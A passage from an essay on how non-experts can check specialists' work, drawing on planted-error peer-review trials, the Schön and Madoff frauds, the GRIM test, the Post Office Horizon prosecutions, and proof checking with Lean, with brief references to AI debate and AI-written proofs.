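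Death rates are still a useful check for someone who can't judge individual treatments. Otero told Columbia Business School, "If you're able to reduce deaths, you're doing a bunch of different things right." But detecting a change in them takes a lot of patients. The average hospital in the Chilean study treated 1,546 patients a quarter. At the death rate before the reform, about 40 of them would die, and an 8% reduction would prevent about three of those deaths. Chance alone would typically move the number of deaths by about six from one quarter to the next. Muñoz and Otero could detect the improvement because they had data on many hospitals over several years, but someone looking at one hospital's quarterly figures probably could not.

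Supervisors may also choose measures because they are easy to count. For most of the period Janke and colleagues studied, the government judged English chief executives mainly on finances and waiting times, and those who missed important targets could lose their jobs. It started adding measures of clinical quality in 2011, because an investigation had uncovered appalling practices at one hospital, Mid-Staffordshire. In a survey the researchers cite, 98% of hospital boards said that quality of care was on the agenda at every meeting, but only about 40% had received formal training in managing it. A lay person can check that a board discussed quality much more easily than whether the discussion was any good.

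The evidence favours managerial skill for running an organisation of specialists. In Chile, medical training alone was not enough, and people with management training did well whether or not they were doctors. Having both skills may be better still, particularly in teaching hospitals, but the studies include too few suitable people to tell. The non-doctors could leave clinical decisions to doctors, but a supervisor who has to decide whether a particular piece of expert work is correct cannot delegate that decision, so success at running a hospital is little evidence that a manager could make it.

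## What reviewers miss: planted errors, Schön and Madoff

A supervisor who cannot tell whether expert work is right can ask an independent expert to read it. Scientific journals do this routinely through peer review, in which other specialists read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it. Several medical journals have tested how much reviewers notice by sending them papers with errors added on purpose.

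### Papers with planted errors

Fiona Godlee of the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. Godlee's team wanted to know whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote a paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither made a clear difference.

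In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They invented a trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to every reviewer for the Annals of Emergency Medicine. About 200 replied:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

Even the reviewers who rejected the paper failed to find most of the major errors. Overall, 68% of reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

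The largest test, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), also examined whether training helps. Over several months, the researchers sent about 600 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-study package, and the rest got no training.

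| | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine planted errors. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved, perhaps through practice. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied a lot between trials. Longer training may work better. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended study of epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, but people who choose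 to study these subjects may already have been more careful readers.

Editors can at least learn which reviewers are good. In a study by Callaham, reviewers whom editors had rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of their ability to find flaws.

### How much is a reviewer worth to a supervisor?

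The counts of errors found probably understate what reviewers can do. One of Godlee's reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. Most of Schroter's reviewers reached the right verdict, which matters more to an editor than how many errors they found.

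But the test papers were much worse than those the BMJ normally sends to reviewers, so a reviewer could miss most of the errors and still reject the paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. If a paper had only one major error and a reviewer had a 29% chance of finding it, the reviewer would miss it 71% of the time.

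Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to notice the same errors, because a third reviewer will mostly repeat what the first two said. Three reviewers who each found 29% of the errors would together find about 64% if their findings were independent. But in all three papers, reviewers most often found the same error, a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers noticed it.

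A supervisor also needs to know how often reviewers reject good work, and these trials can't show that because all the papers were bad. When rejections rose from 76% to 92%, the trained reviewers also found more errors, so harshness alone doesn't explain the rise, but it may have contributed.

### Jan Hendrik Schön

The reviewers in Schroter's study could have found every planted error by reading the paper. A reviewer has a much harder job when the paper describes a sensible experiment but the author made up the data.

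Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist, joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent, in 1998. According to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*, he and his collaborators, including his mentor Bertram Batlogg, produced more than ninety articles by 2002. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that the group excited physicists for more than two years with claims that it had made organic materials work as lasers, single-molecule transistors, and superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance.

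Other laboratories tried to repeat this work and mostly failed. Those failures should have counted against the results, but Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* reports that people took them as evidence of how good the Bell Labs group was. They credited Christian Kloc's exceptionally pure crystals, Schön's ingenuity as an experimenter, and Batlogg's standing as one of the most eminent people in the field. This explanation could have been right, because some experiments are difficult to copy. But it meant that failed replications no longer counted against Schön, so physicists lost their best outcome check.

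In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Lucent's investigators, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), found that no colleague had witnessed any of Schön's most significant results. Other people supplied the starting materials, but Schön made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone, with minor exceptions. He coated the devices with an insulating layer using a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. Some physicists later found it hard to understand why Batlogg had never gone there to watch.

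Bell Labs managers learned of problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping. John Rowell, a former director of the laboratory, recalled a much stricter internal review in earlier years and suspected that people had forgotten or abandoned it. The journals had sent the papers to referees, but Donald Levy, who edited the Journal of Chemical Physics, told Physics Today that referees could not have been expected to detect the fraud because they have to assume that authors act in good faith. He thought that screening every paper for fraud would be very damaging.

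### Identical noise

Some of Schön's colleagues at Bell Labs eventually noticed that graphs in two papers, one in Nature and one in Science, looked very similar, and they told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* explains that the papers described transistors made from slightly different materials. When someone laid one curve over the other, every wiggle in the noise at both ends matched.

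Noise is the small random variation in any real measurement. Two experiments can produce curves of the same shape if the physics is the same, but their noise should differ, just as two people who each toss a coin a hundred times should not get the same sequence of heads and tails. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a corrected one.

A single mix-up was believable. But when Paul McEuen of Cornell then enlarged and compared graphs from many of Schön's papers, he found the same curves in papers on different subjects (Salon, 2002). According to *Engineering Ethics*, he and Sohn eventually found duplicated data in six papers. On 10 May 2002 they alerted Schön, Batlogg, the managers of Bell Labs and the editors of both journals.

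Someone who has never studied physics can lay one graph over another. They would need to know that noise should not repeat, which takes about a minute to explain, and they would need a reason to compare those two graphs. Physicists already understood noise, but they had been reading the papers for their physics. A supervisor who couldn't judge claims about organic superconductors could still have asked an assistant to compare every graph.

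### What the Beasley committee could still check

Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, which examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Most of the evidence the committee wanted was already gone. Schön had not kept systematic laboratory records, and he had deleted virtually all his raw data, reportedly because his old computer lacked the memory. His devices had broken during measurement or in transit, or he had discarded them. The coating machine no longer produced the results that had made the experiments possible. The committee concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute his claims.

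The committee could still show that Schön had misrepresented data, because electronic drafts of his papers contained the numbers behind the graphs. In a paper on superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic, two curves supposedly showed measurements under different conditions. The committee found that one curve was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Anyone with the two columns of numbers and a calculator could have found this by dividing one by the other.

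Other findings required a physicist's knowledge. In a paper on carbon-60, a superconducting transition was sharper than the committee expected in such a thin layer. Schön admitted that part of the curve came from a formula, and said, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better." He maintained that he had observed the effects he reported. McEuen, who had found the duplicate curves by matching graphs, told Physics Today that he hadn't known about any invented data and was shocked by it. His simple check was enough to start an investigation but revealed only part of the fraud.

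### The duty of a senior co-author

The committee cleared all of Schön's co-authors of misconduct. Whether they had done enough to make sure the results were valid was much harder to decide, because scientists had no widely accepted rule for how much checking co-authors should do. A German research agency held that authors are "always jointly responsible" for a paper. Brinkman agreed with the committee that this standard was unworkable, since someone who contributes a crystal may have no part in the detailed research. The committee instead considered each person's expertise, seniority and role.

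On that basis the committee thought that most of the co-authors had met their responsibilities. Its main concern was Batlogg, the senior co-author, whose case it left unresolved. He had acted properly once people brought him specific concerns. But he must have known how much attention such extraordinary results would attract, and the committee wondered whether he should have insisted on exceptional proof earlier. Batlogg said that he had asked for additional data and experimental details, and that in retrospect this was not enough.

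Batlogg had far more expertise than most supervisors, but it was of limited use while he was judging material Schön had prepared. Asking to see the original files, or having a second person measure a device, would have required very little knowledge of superconductors. Bell Labs afterwards required researchers to archive their computerized records, correct entries by striking them out rather than overwriting them, and post manuscripts internally for comment. A manager who knows no physics can enforce most of these rules.

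Checking colleagues this way can be a burden. Kloc sent crystals to groups around the world and could not watch each of them take measurements. Arthur Ramirez, a physicist who had tried to reproduce the results, thought it would be wrong to change how science works because of Schön and one other recent case. He may be right about watching every experiment, but keeping the raw data takes little effort, and a laboratory can save its closest checks for the few results that would matter most if they were true. Missing records also don't prove fraud. Bell Labs' managers knew about the poor record-keeping months before the scandal but had no reason to think it meant something worse.

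### Bernard Madoff's missing trades

Batlogg asked Schön for more information about Schön's own experiments. Similarly, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, relied on records from Bernard Madoff.

Madoff told his clients that he bought shares in large companies and limited losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, using other clients' deposits to pay withdrawals. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

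The following August, the SEC's Inspector General published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. It counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, which led to three examinations and two investigations. The first complaint concerned a firm that offered "100%" safe investments and turned out to have placed all its clients' money with Madoff. The second came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and concluded that they were impossible. He sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and the last listed about thirty warning signs. Some required an understanding of options, but others did not, such as Madoff's claim to have lost money in only seven months out of fourteen and a half years.

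The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had a financial reason to protect Madoff, and put much of the blame on inexperience. Many of the examiners on the 2004 team were lawyers who had done few examinations. The lawyer who did most of the work on the 2006 investigation had joined the SEC nineteen months earlier, soon after law school, and had never led an investigation. Staff also doubted Markopolos because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him, and they thought he might want a reward. He had the expertise they lacked, but they did not know how much to trust him, the same difficulty Goldman's novice has with rival experts.

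The examiners did not have to settle that question. They could have asked someone other than Madoff whether the trades had happened, and they came close several times:

| Year | Whom the SEC could ask | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers | Staff obtained its records from Madoff instead |
| 2004 | The brokers' own regulator, NASD | Staff drafted a letter asking for trading data but did not send it |
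| 2005 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity in the period, and staff did not follow this up |
| 2006 | NASD | It reported no options positions on the date in question, and staff did not follow this up |
| 2006 | European firms that supposedly traded options with Madoff | Staff drafted a letter but did not send it |

Staff said they had held back the 2004 letter because the data would take too long to review, but they didn't need to review much of it. On 31 January 2005, one large client's statement showed about $2.5 billion in shares of leading American companies. The Depository Trust Company's records for that day show that Madoff's whole firm held less than $18 million of those shares, under 1% of what that one client supposedly owned. This simple outcome check works whether or not the examiner understands how the strategy was supposed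 to make money.

Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company in 2006 and assumed they would soon catch him. He later told the Inspector General that he was astonished when they didn't follow up.

The examiners did need one kind of expertise, skill at checking, and they lacked it. In 2004 and 2005 they concentrated on whether Madoff was front-running, which means trading for himself ahead of his customers' orders, and so they took it for granted that there were trades. An experienced auditor would have confirmed first that the assets existed, and would have known to get the confirmation directly from the outside party. This skill carries over from one investment firm to another. A supervisor can learn it, or hire someone who has it, without learning each specialist's business.

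### Checks that need only arithmetic

Sometimes there is no outside party to ask, but the specialist's own numbers are inconsistent. *The GRIM Test* (2017), by Nick Brown and James Heathers, describes one way to find such inconsistencies in averages of whole numbers.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated something on a scale from 1 to 7, and that their average rating was 3.47. Each person gave a whole number, so the ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives an average of 3.46, rounded to two decimal places, and a total of 98 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong.

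With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can occur. An author who made up an average with random decimals would have a 72% chance of failing the test. The chance that five such averages would all pass is 0.28⁵, or about 1 in 580. The test gets weaker as the number of people grows, and at 100 or more it cannot catch any average given to two decimal places, because every ending is possible.

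Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology papers and found 71 they could test for impossible averages. About half had at least one, and more than a fifth had several. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received it for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. An impossible average is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but it is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a typing error could cause it, or the author could have forgotten to mention that one person skipped the question.

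Ordinary reading seems a poor way to find contradictions like these. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an editorial's account of a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. A supervisor could instead have a clerk or a computer program run the GRIM test on every suitable number, at almost no cost.

A paper can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. An author who invents individual answers and averages them correctly will pass the GRIM test. More importantly, most scientists who make mistakes are honest, and their mistakes are often in a study's design or conclusions. Suppose doctors compare two treatments but give the new one mostly to patients who were already healthier. The averages are possible, the raw data are all there, and the hospital confirms that every patient exists. The new treatment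 still looks better than it is, and only someone who understands how a trial should assign its patients will see why. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study caught this kind of error more often than any other, but among those who did not reject the papers, fewer than 40% noticed it.

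## Judges and the Post Office's Horizon system

From late 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting and till system from Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. Sub-postmasters run most of these branches under contract. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* gives a higher figure of around 1,000 people wrongly prosecuted, probably because it includes cases brought by other bodies.

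In 2019 a High Court judge examined the same software and found many faults. Like the judges and juries in the earlier trials, he was not a software engineer, but he heard from experts on both sides and saw Fujitsu's own records of what had gone wrong.

### What a shortfall shows

The Post Office's auditors visited branches and counted the cash, but they relied on Horizon for the amount that should have been there. A shortfall is the difference between those two numbers, so the audits were not an independent outcome check of the kind that would have exposed Madoff.

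Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as two entries, for example £10 less stock and £10 more cash. If someone makes only one of the entries, the totals don't balance, which reveals the mistake. But if the software records a whole transaction twice, the totals still balance, so this check doesn't reveal the error.

Horizon also worked most of the time. According to the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019), it handled about 6 million transactions a day, or roughly 2 billion a year. Even if it got only one in ten million wrong, it would produce about 200 wrong entries a year. The cases that reach a court come from branches where the figures didn't match, and false shortfalls are much more common there than in branches generally. So even if a jury correctly believed that Horizon was very reliable, it could not conclude from that that a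 particular shortfall was real.

### The computer is presumed to be right

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working correctly, but that if the defence can show it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

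A sub-postmaster needed records to raise that doubt, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held them. The Solicitors Journal article reports that the Post Office had itself argued for the change in the law. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who calls the change a "colossal" error because it was based on the assumption that users would usually notice a computer's mistakes.

The presumption may have mattered less than its critics suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. It could still have influenced lawyers and judges without being mentioned. But the rule it replaced was not very demanding. A certificate from someone responsible for running the computer could satisfy it, and in *Shephard* the House of Lords even accepted a store detective's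 evidence that a shop's computerised tills had been working. Under the old rule, the Post Office would presumably have asked Fujitsu to vouch for Horizon, which it did anyway.

### Fujitsu's engineer

Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew Horizon in great detail, provided evidence for several prosecutions. He was a specialist but not an independent expert, because he worked for the company that had supplied the software.

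On 29 September 2010 Jenkins wrote a report on a fault, affecting about 60 branches, that made discrepancies disappear from a sub-postmaster's screen while they remained in the central accounts. The following month he was the prosecution's expert at the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, and the jury convicted her without hearing about this fault. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon, so it could not have caused the shortfall at her branch. But if the jury had heard about it, they would have known that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the user knowing.

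Having her own computer expert, Charles McLachlan, was not enough to protect Misra. He could suggest ways Horizon might have failed, but without the full records he could not show that it had.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had known about bugs and left them out of his statements, and that it should not use him as an expert again. Convicted sub-postmasters did not see this advice until 2020. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

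Sub-postmasters who complained outside the criminal courts had similar trouble. When one of them, Mrs Stubbs, disputed her shortfalls, the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. According to the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation*, the investigation seems to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

### How the convictions fell

In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard appeals from 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. The court quashed 39 of the convictions. Middle Templar's *Abuse at the Post Office* explains that it did so because the prosecutions had been an abuse of process, and calls the failures to disclose evidence remarkable. The other three appeals failed because those cases had not depended on Horizon's figures being right.

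Reviewing hundreds more cases one at a time would have taken years, so in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. This probably cleared a few people who had stolen money, but by then it was often impossible to tell who they were.

### Two experts and the error logs

These appeals followed a High Court civil case, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), in which 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. The judge, Peter Fraser, was a lawyer by training. He also headed the Technology and Construction Court, which hears technical disputes, so he had more practice with expert evidence than most judges and far more than a jury.

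Each side had a software expert. Jason Coyne, for the sub-postmasters, worked through thousands of records that Fujitsu's support staff had made when branches reported problems. These included "PEAKs", which track individual problems, and "KELs", which describe known errors. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, made what he called a "high level" analysis of how the system was designed to catch mistakes.

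The experts also had to write joint statements of what they agreed on. They listed 29 possible bugs and said there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 of them had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Worden, the Post Office's own expert, accepted the figure of 12. Because the experts agreed that many of the bugs existed, Fraser did not have to choose between them on those bugs, as the novice does in Goldman's problem. Coyne also made concessions. He accepted in cross-examination that the current version of Horizon was "relatively robust", though such a system could still have produced false shortfalls.

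Because Worden had not gone through the logs in as much detail as Coyne, the Post Office could not answer many of Coyne's points with expert evidence of its own. Its lawyers relied instead on written arguments, including a 137-page section on the bugs. When the sub-postmasters objected that some claims in that section were not in evidence, the Post Office produced a schedule of 175 entries. Of the 115 entries that relied on documents, only 28 cited documents that anyone had mentioned at the trial. Fraser gave less weight to the other documents because nobody had had a chance to question a witness about them.

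### The £8,000 transfer that became £32,000

One of the 29 was the Dalmellington bug. Some sub-postmasters run "outreach" services from places such as a van or a village hall, and send cash to them from their main branch. In October 2015 the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 this way, but Horizon recorded a transfer of £32,000.

Fujitsu opened a log entry, PEAK PC0246949, on 13 October. Its engineers worked out what had happened:

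1. Horizon logged the user out automatically but failed to close a piece of software that had started when the user logged on.
2. The user logged back in and made the transfer.
3. Horizon checked its list of unfinished tasks, found the leftover one, and wrongly concluded that the transfer was incomplete.
4. The transfer screen therefore stayed open, and each time the user pressed "enter", Horizon recorded the same £8,000 again.

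The user pressed "enter" three more times, so Horizon recorded four transfers. Fujitsu then looked for other cases by searching for barcodes that appeared twice, since every pouch of cash has its own. It found 112 possible cases since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. The Post Office or the sub-postmaster had corrected 108 of these at the time, but nobody had recognised that a bug was causing them. Fujitsu released a fix in January 2016.

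The Post Office argued that the bug's effects had been only temporary, since people had corrected the accounts. Worden said Horizon could easily detect such errors. Fraser rejected this because there were many cases in which Horizon had not detected them. The Post Office also argued that an outsider could not distinguish this bug from a user entering the same cash twice by mistake. Fraser replied that this helped the sub-postmasters, because it meant a software fault could look exactly like human error.

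Fraser found that Dalmellington was a software bug with a lasting effect on branch accounts, although on the evidence no sub-postmaster had ended up paying for it. He and Worden disagreed about whether "lasting" was the right word. Worden called an error temporary if someone later corrected it, while Fraser pointed out that the corrections came from outside Horizon. They were disagreeing about how to describe the facts, and deciding that took no knowledge of software.

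Fraser could reject several of the Post Office's other arguments in the same way, by comparing them with dates and statements in the record:

| What the Post Office argued | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Fujitsu's reports found the fault that Jenkins described in 2010 without sub-postmasters having to report it | One log entry began with a call from a sub-postmaster who was £109 out |
| The effects of another bug, Callendar Square, ended in 2006 | Worden testified that its underlying cause had produced symptoms over the whole period, which Fraser took to mean until 2010 |
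| Fujitsu fixed the Dalmellington bug without delay | Cases went back to 2010, and the fix came in 2016 |

Fraser acknowledged that an experienced programmer might find parts of his technical account superficial or not wholly accurate. He also made a small arithmetic error, giving 93 Dalmellington cases for the years before 2015 when his figures add up to 96. Neither problem affected his findings. A more serious limitation is that he depended on faults that Fujitsu had noticed and recorded. If a bug had never appeared in the logs, Coyne would have had little chance of finding it, and Fraser even less.

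### What made the difference?

Access to the logs probably mattered most. Misra had an expert but not the logs, and she lost. The logs alone would not have been enough, because a judge could not have gone through thousands of entries and known which were important. Coyne could, and the Post Office had a strong incentive to point out his mistakes.

Cross-examination helped clarify facts that the documents left unclear. Torstein Godeseth of Fujitsu, a witness for the Post Office, accepted under questioning that the Callendar Square bug had probably been in Horizon since 2000. A Fujitsu employee had already written in a 2006 email that the problem had been "around for years". The Post Office complained that it had too little time to question Coyne properly about this bug, but its lawyers had cross-examined him for four days.

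The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. No one accused over a single shortfall could have paid for a trial like this. The sub-postmasters could afford it only because there were hundreds of them and outside investors funded the case in return for a share of the proceeds. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, notes that legal costs and payments to these funders took much of what the claimants won. They settled for £57.75 million and kept roughly £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each.

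Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude from the case that a party needs a realistic case and carefully prepared expert and factual evidence. They represented the winning side, so they had reason to think well of its preparation. But their point suggests that the gap between the two sides' evidence was unusually wide. Fraser's task would have been much harder if both experts had been equally thorough.

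### When opposing experts don't help

Other evidence on how lay people handle experts in court is less encouraging. In the United States, judges have to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. One criterion is whether a theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be wrong. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state judges. Most supported judges having this role, but only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and about 4% clearly understood error rates.

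These figures may make judges look worse than they are, because explaining a concept in a survey is different from applying it in a trial after lawyers and experts have spent days on it. But Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges a more practical test. They described a psychological study that an expert wanted to present, and gave some judges versions with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence.

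Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice such flaws. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the first expert's research was either sound or flawed, and some also read evidence from a second expert who criticised it. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. If jurors become equally sceptical of both, the evidence they still accept is no more reliable than before. The same could happen in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less expert judge.

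These jurors read a short transcript and could not ask questions, while Fraser had weeks of evidence and wrote out his reasons, which an appeal court could check. The kind of question was probably just as important. A lay person has to understand the method to decide whether a study needed a control group. Whether Horizon recorded £32,000 when someone transferred £8,000 is a question about an event, and there was a record of it. Opposed experts seem to help a lay judge most when they can turn a dispute about method into one about a recorded event, which isn't always possible. If Coyne and Worden had disagreed only about whether Horizon's overall design was sound, Fraser would have been in much the same position as the jurors.

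### The inquiry and the law since

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, mainly covering the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. Williams also found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept saying that the system's data was always accurate.

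The government has been reconsidering the presumption that computers work properly. In January 2025 it asked for views on changing the rule. The change would cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, because ordinary cases would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It adds that no change to the presumption would stop someone from misleading a court, though a change might help defendants challenge computer evidence.

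Some members of the House of Lords wanted to act sooner. An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* would have let courts use computer evidence if nobody challenged it or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This rule would work much better if the defence could also see the error logs, because a judge with no software training would have to decide what counts as reliable. The government did not accept the amendment. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported another attempt in February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that when the Lords debated the matter again on 10 March, one peer complained that the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable was still in place. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a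 "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

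## Proofs that referees could not finish checking

Mr Justice Fraser could settle many of the disputes about Horizon because Fujitsu had recorded what went wrong. A mathematician checking a proof needs no outside records, because the whole argument should be on the page, and a reader with enough skill and patience can check it line by line. But some proofs are so long that even specialists give up before they finish, and mathematicians now have computers do the checking. People who cannot follow a proof can also rely on this check, as long as they know what the computer has checked.

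### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998. It consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009).

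A panel of referees worked on the proof for years and gave up before they had checked everything. Accounts usually report that they were 99% certain it was correct. This was a strong endorsement, but it was hard for an editor to use, because the referees could not say where an error might be and had no energy left to look for one. Like the shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, the figure was a judgment, not a measured error rate.

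In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the proof in a form that a computer could check completely. The team finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) explains that they used two programs, HOL Light and Isabelle. An ordinary computer can check the main statement in about five hours, but this statement only reduces the conjecture to three very large calculations, which the team also had to verify. A journal published the work in 2017, nineteen years after the original proof.

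### What a proof assistant does

HOL Light and Isabelle are proof assistants. Another one, Lean, is now the usual choice for AI systems that do mathematics. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language, which leaves no room for ambiguity.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, using any method they like.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, each of which has to follow from earlier steps or basic axioms by one of a few fixed rules.
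4. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

Similarly, someone who knows only the rules of chess can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's game was legal and that the last one was checkmate, without knowing why the grandmaster made any of the moves.

The kernel is the only part of the software that has to be right. If the code that expands the proof has a bug, or the AI that wrote the proof made a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Specialists can inspect a small kernel much more thoroughly than a large program. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it independently. Two kernels written by different people in different programming languages are unlikely to contain the same bug.

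A human supervisor who misses some of the wrong work accepts more of it when the specialist is less reliable. But a proof assistant with a sound kernel accepts essentially no invalid proofs, so what it accepts is right even if the specialist is wrong 99 times out of 100. It also rejects correct arguments unless someone has spelled out every step.

Spelling out the steps of a proof used to take people years. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need roughly 132,800 hours to formalise one 166-page paper, or 800 hours a page. An AI system formalised the paper in 17 hours.

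People can formalise a proof that they don't fully understand. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin didn't fully understand the proof, but verified it in Lean with only minor corrections and simplified it, according to the software's website, Lean (2026).

### When 2 − 3 equals 0

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

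Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. For example, 2 − 3 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

Suppose someone wants to know whether this equation has a solution in positive whole numbers:

*x*² + 1 − 3*y*² = 0

The equation *x*² + 1 − 3*y*² = 0 has no whole-number solutions, because *x*² + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, while 3*y*² leaves 0. But if *x* and *y* are natural numbers in Lean, where subtraction never goes below 0, then *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 give 2 − 3 = 0. Lean would accept this as proof that the equation has a solution. The proof would be valid and the formula would look the same as the one on paper, but a reader would believe something false.

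The fix is to tell Lean that *x* and *y* are integers, which can be negative. An experienced Lean user would know to look for this, but a lay supervisor who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not.

Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof millions. But the checker must still know both Lean and the subject, and must also check the definitions the statement depends on.

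### A proof that came without a paper

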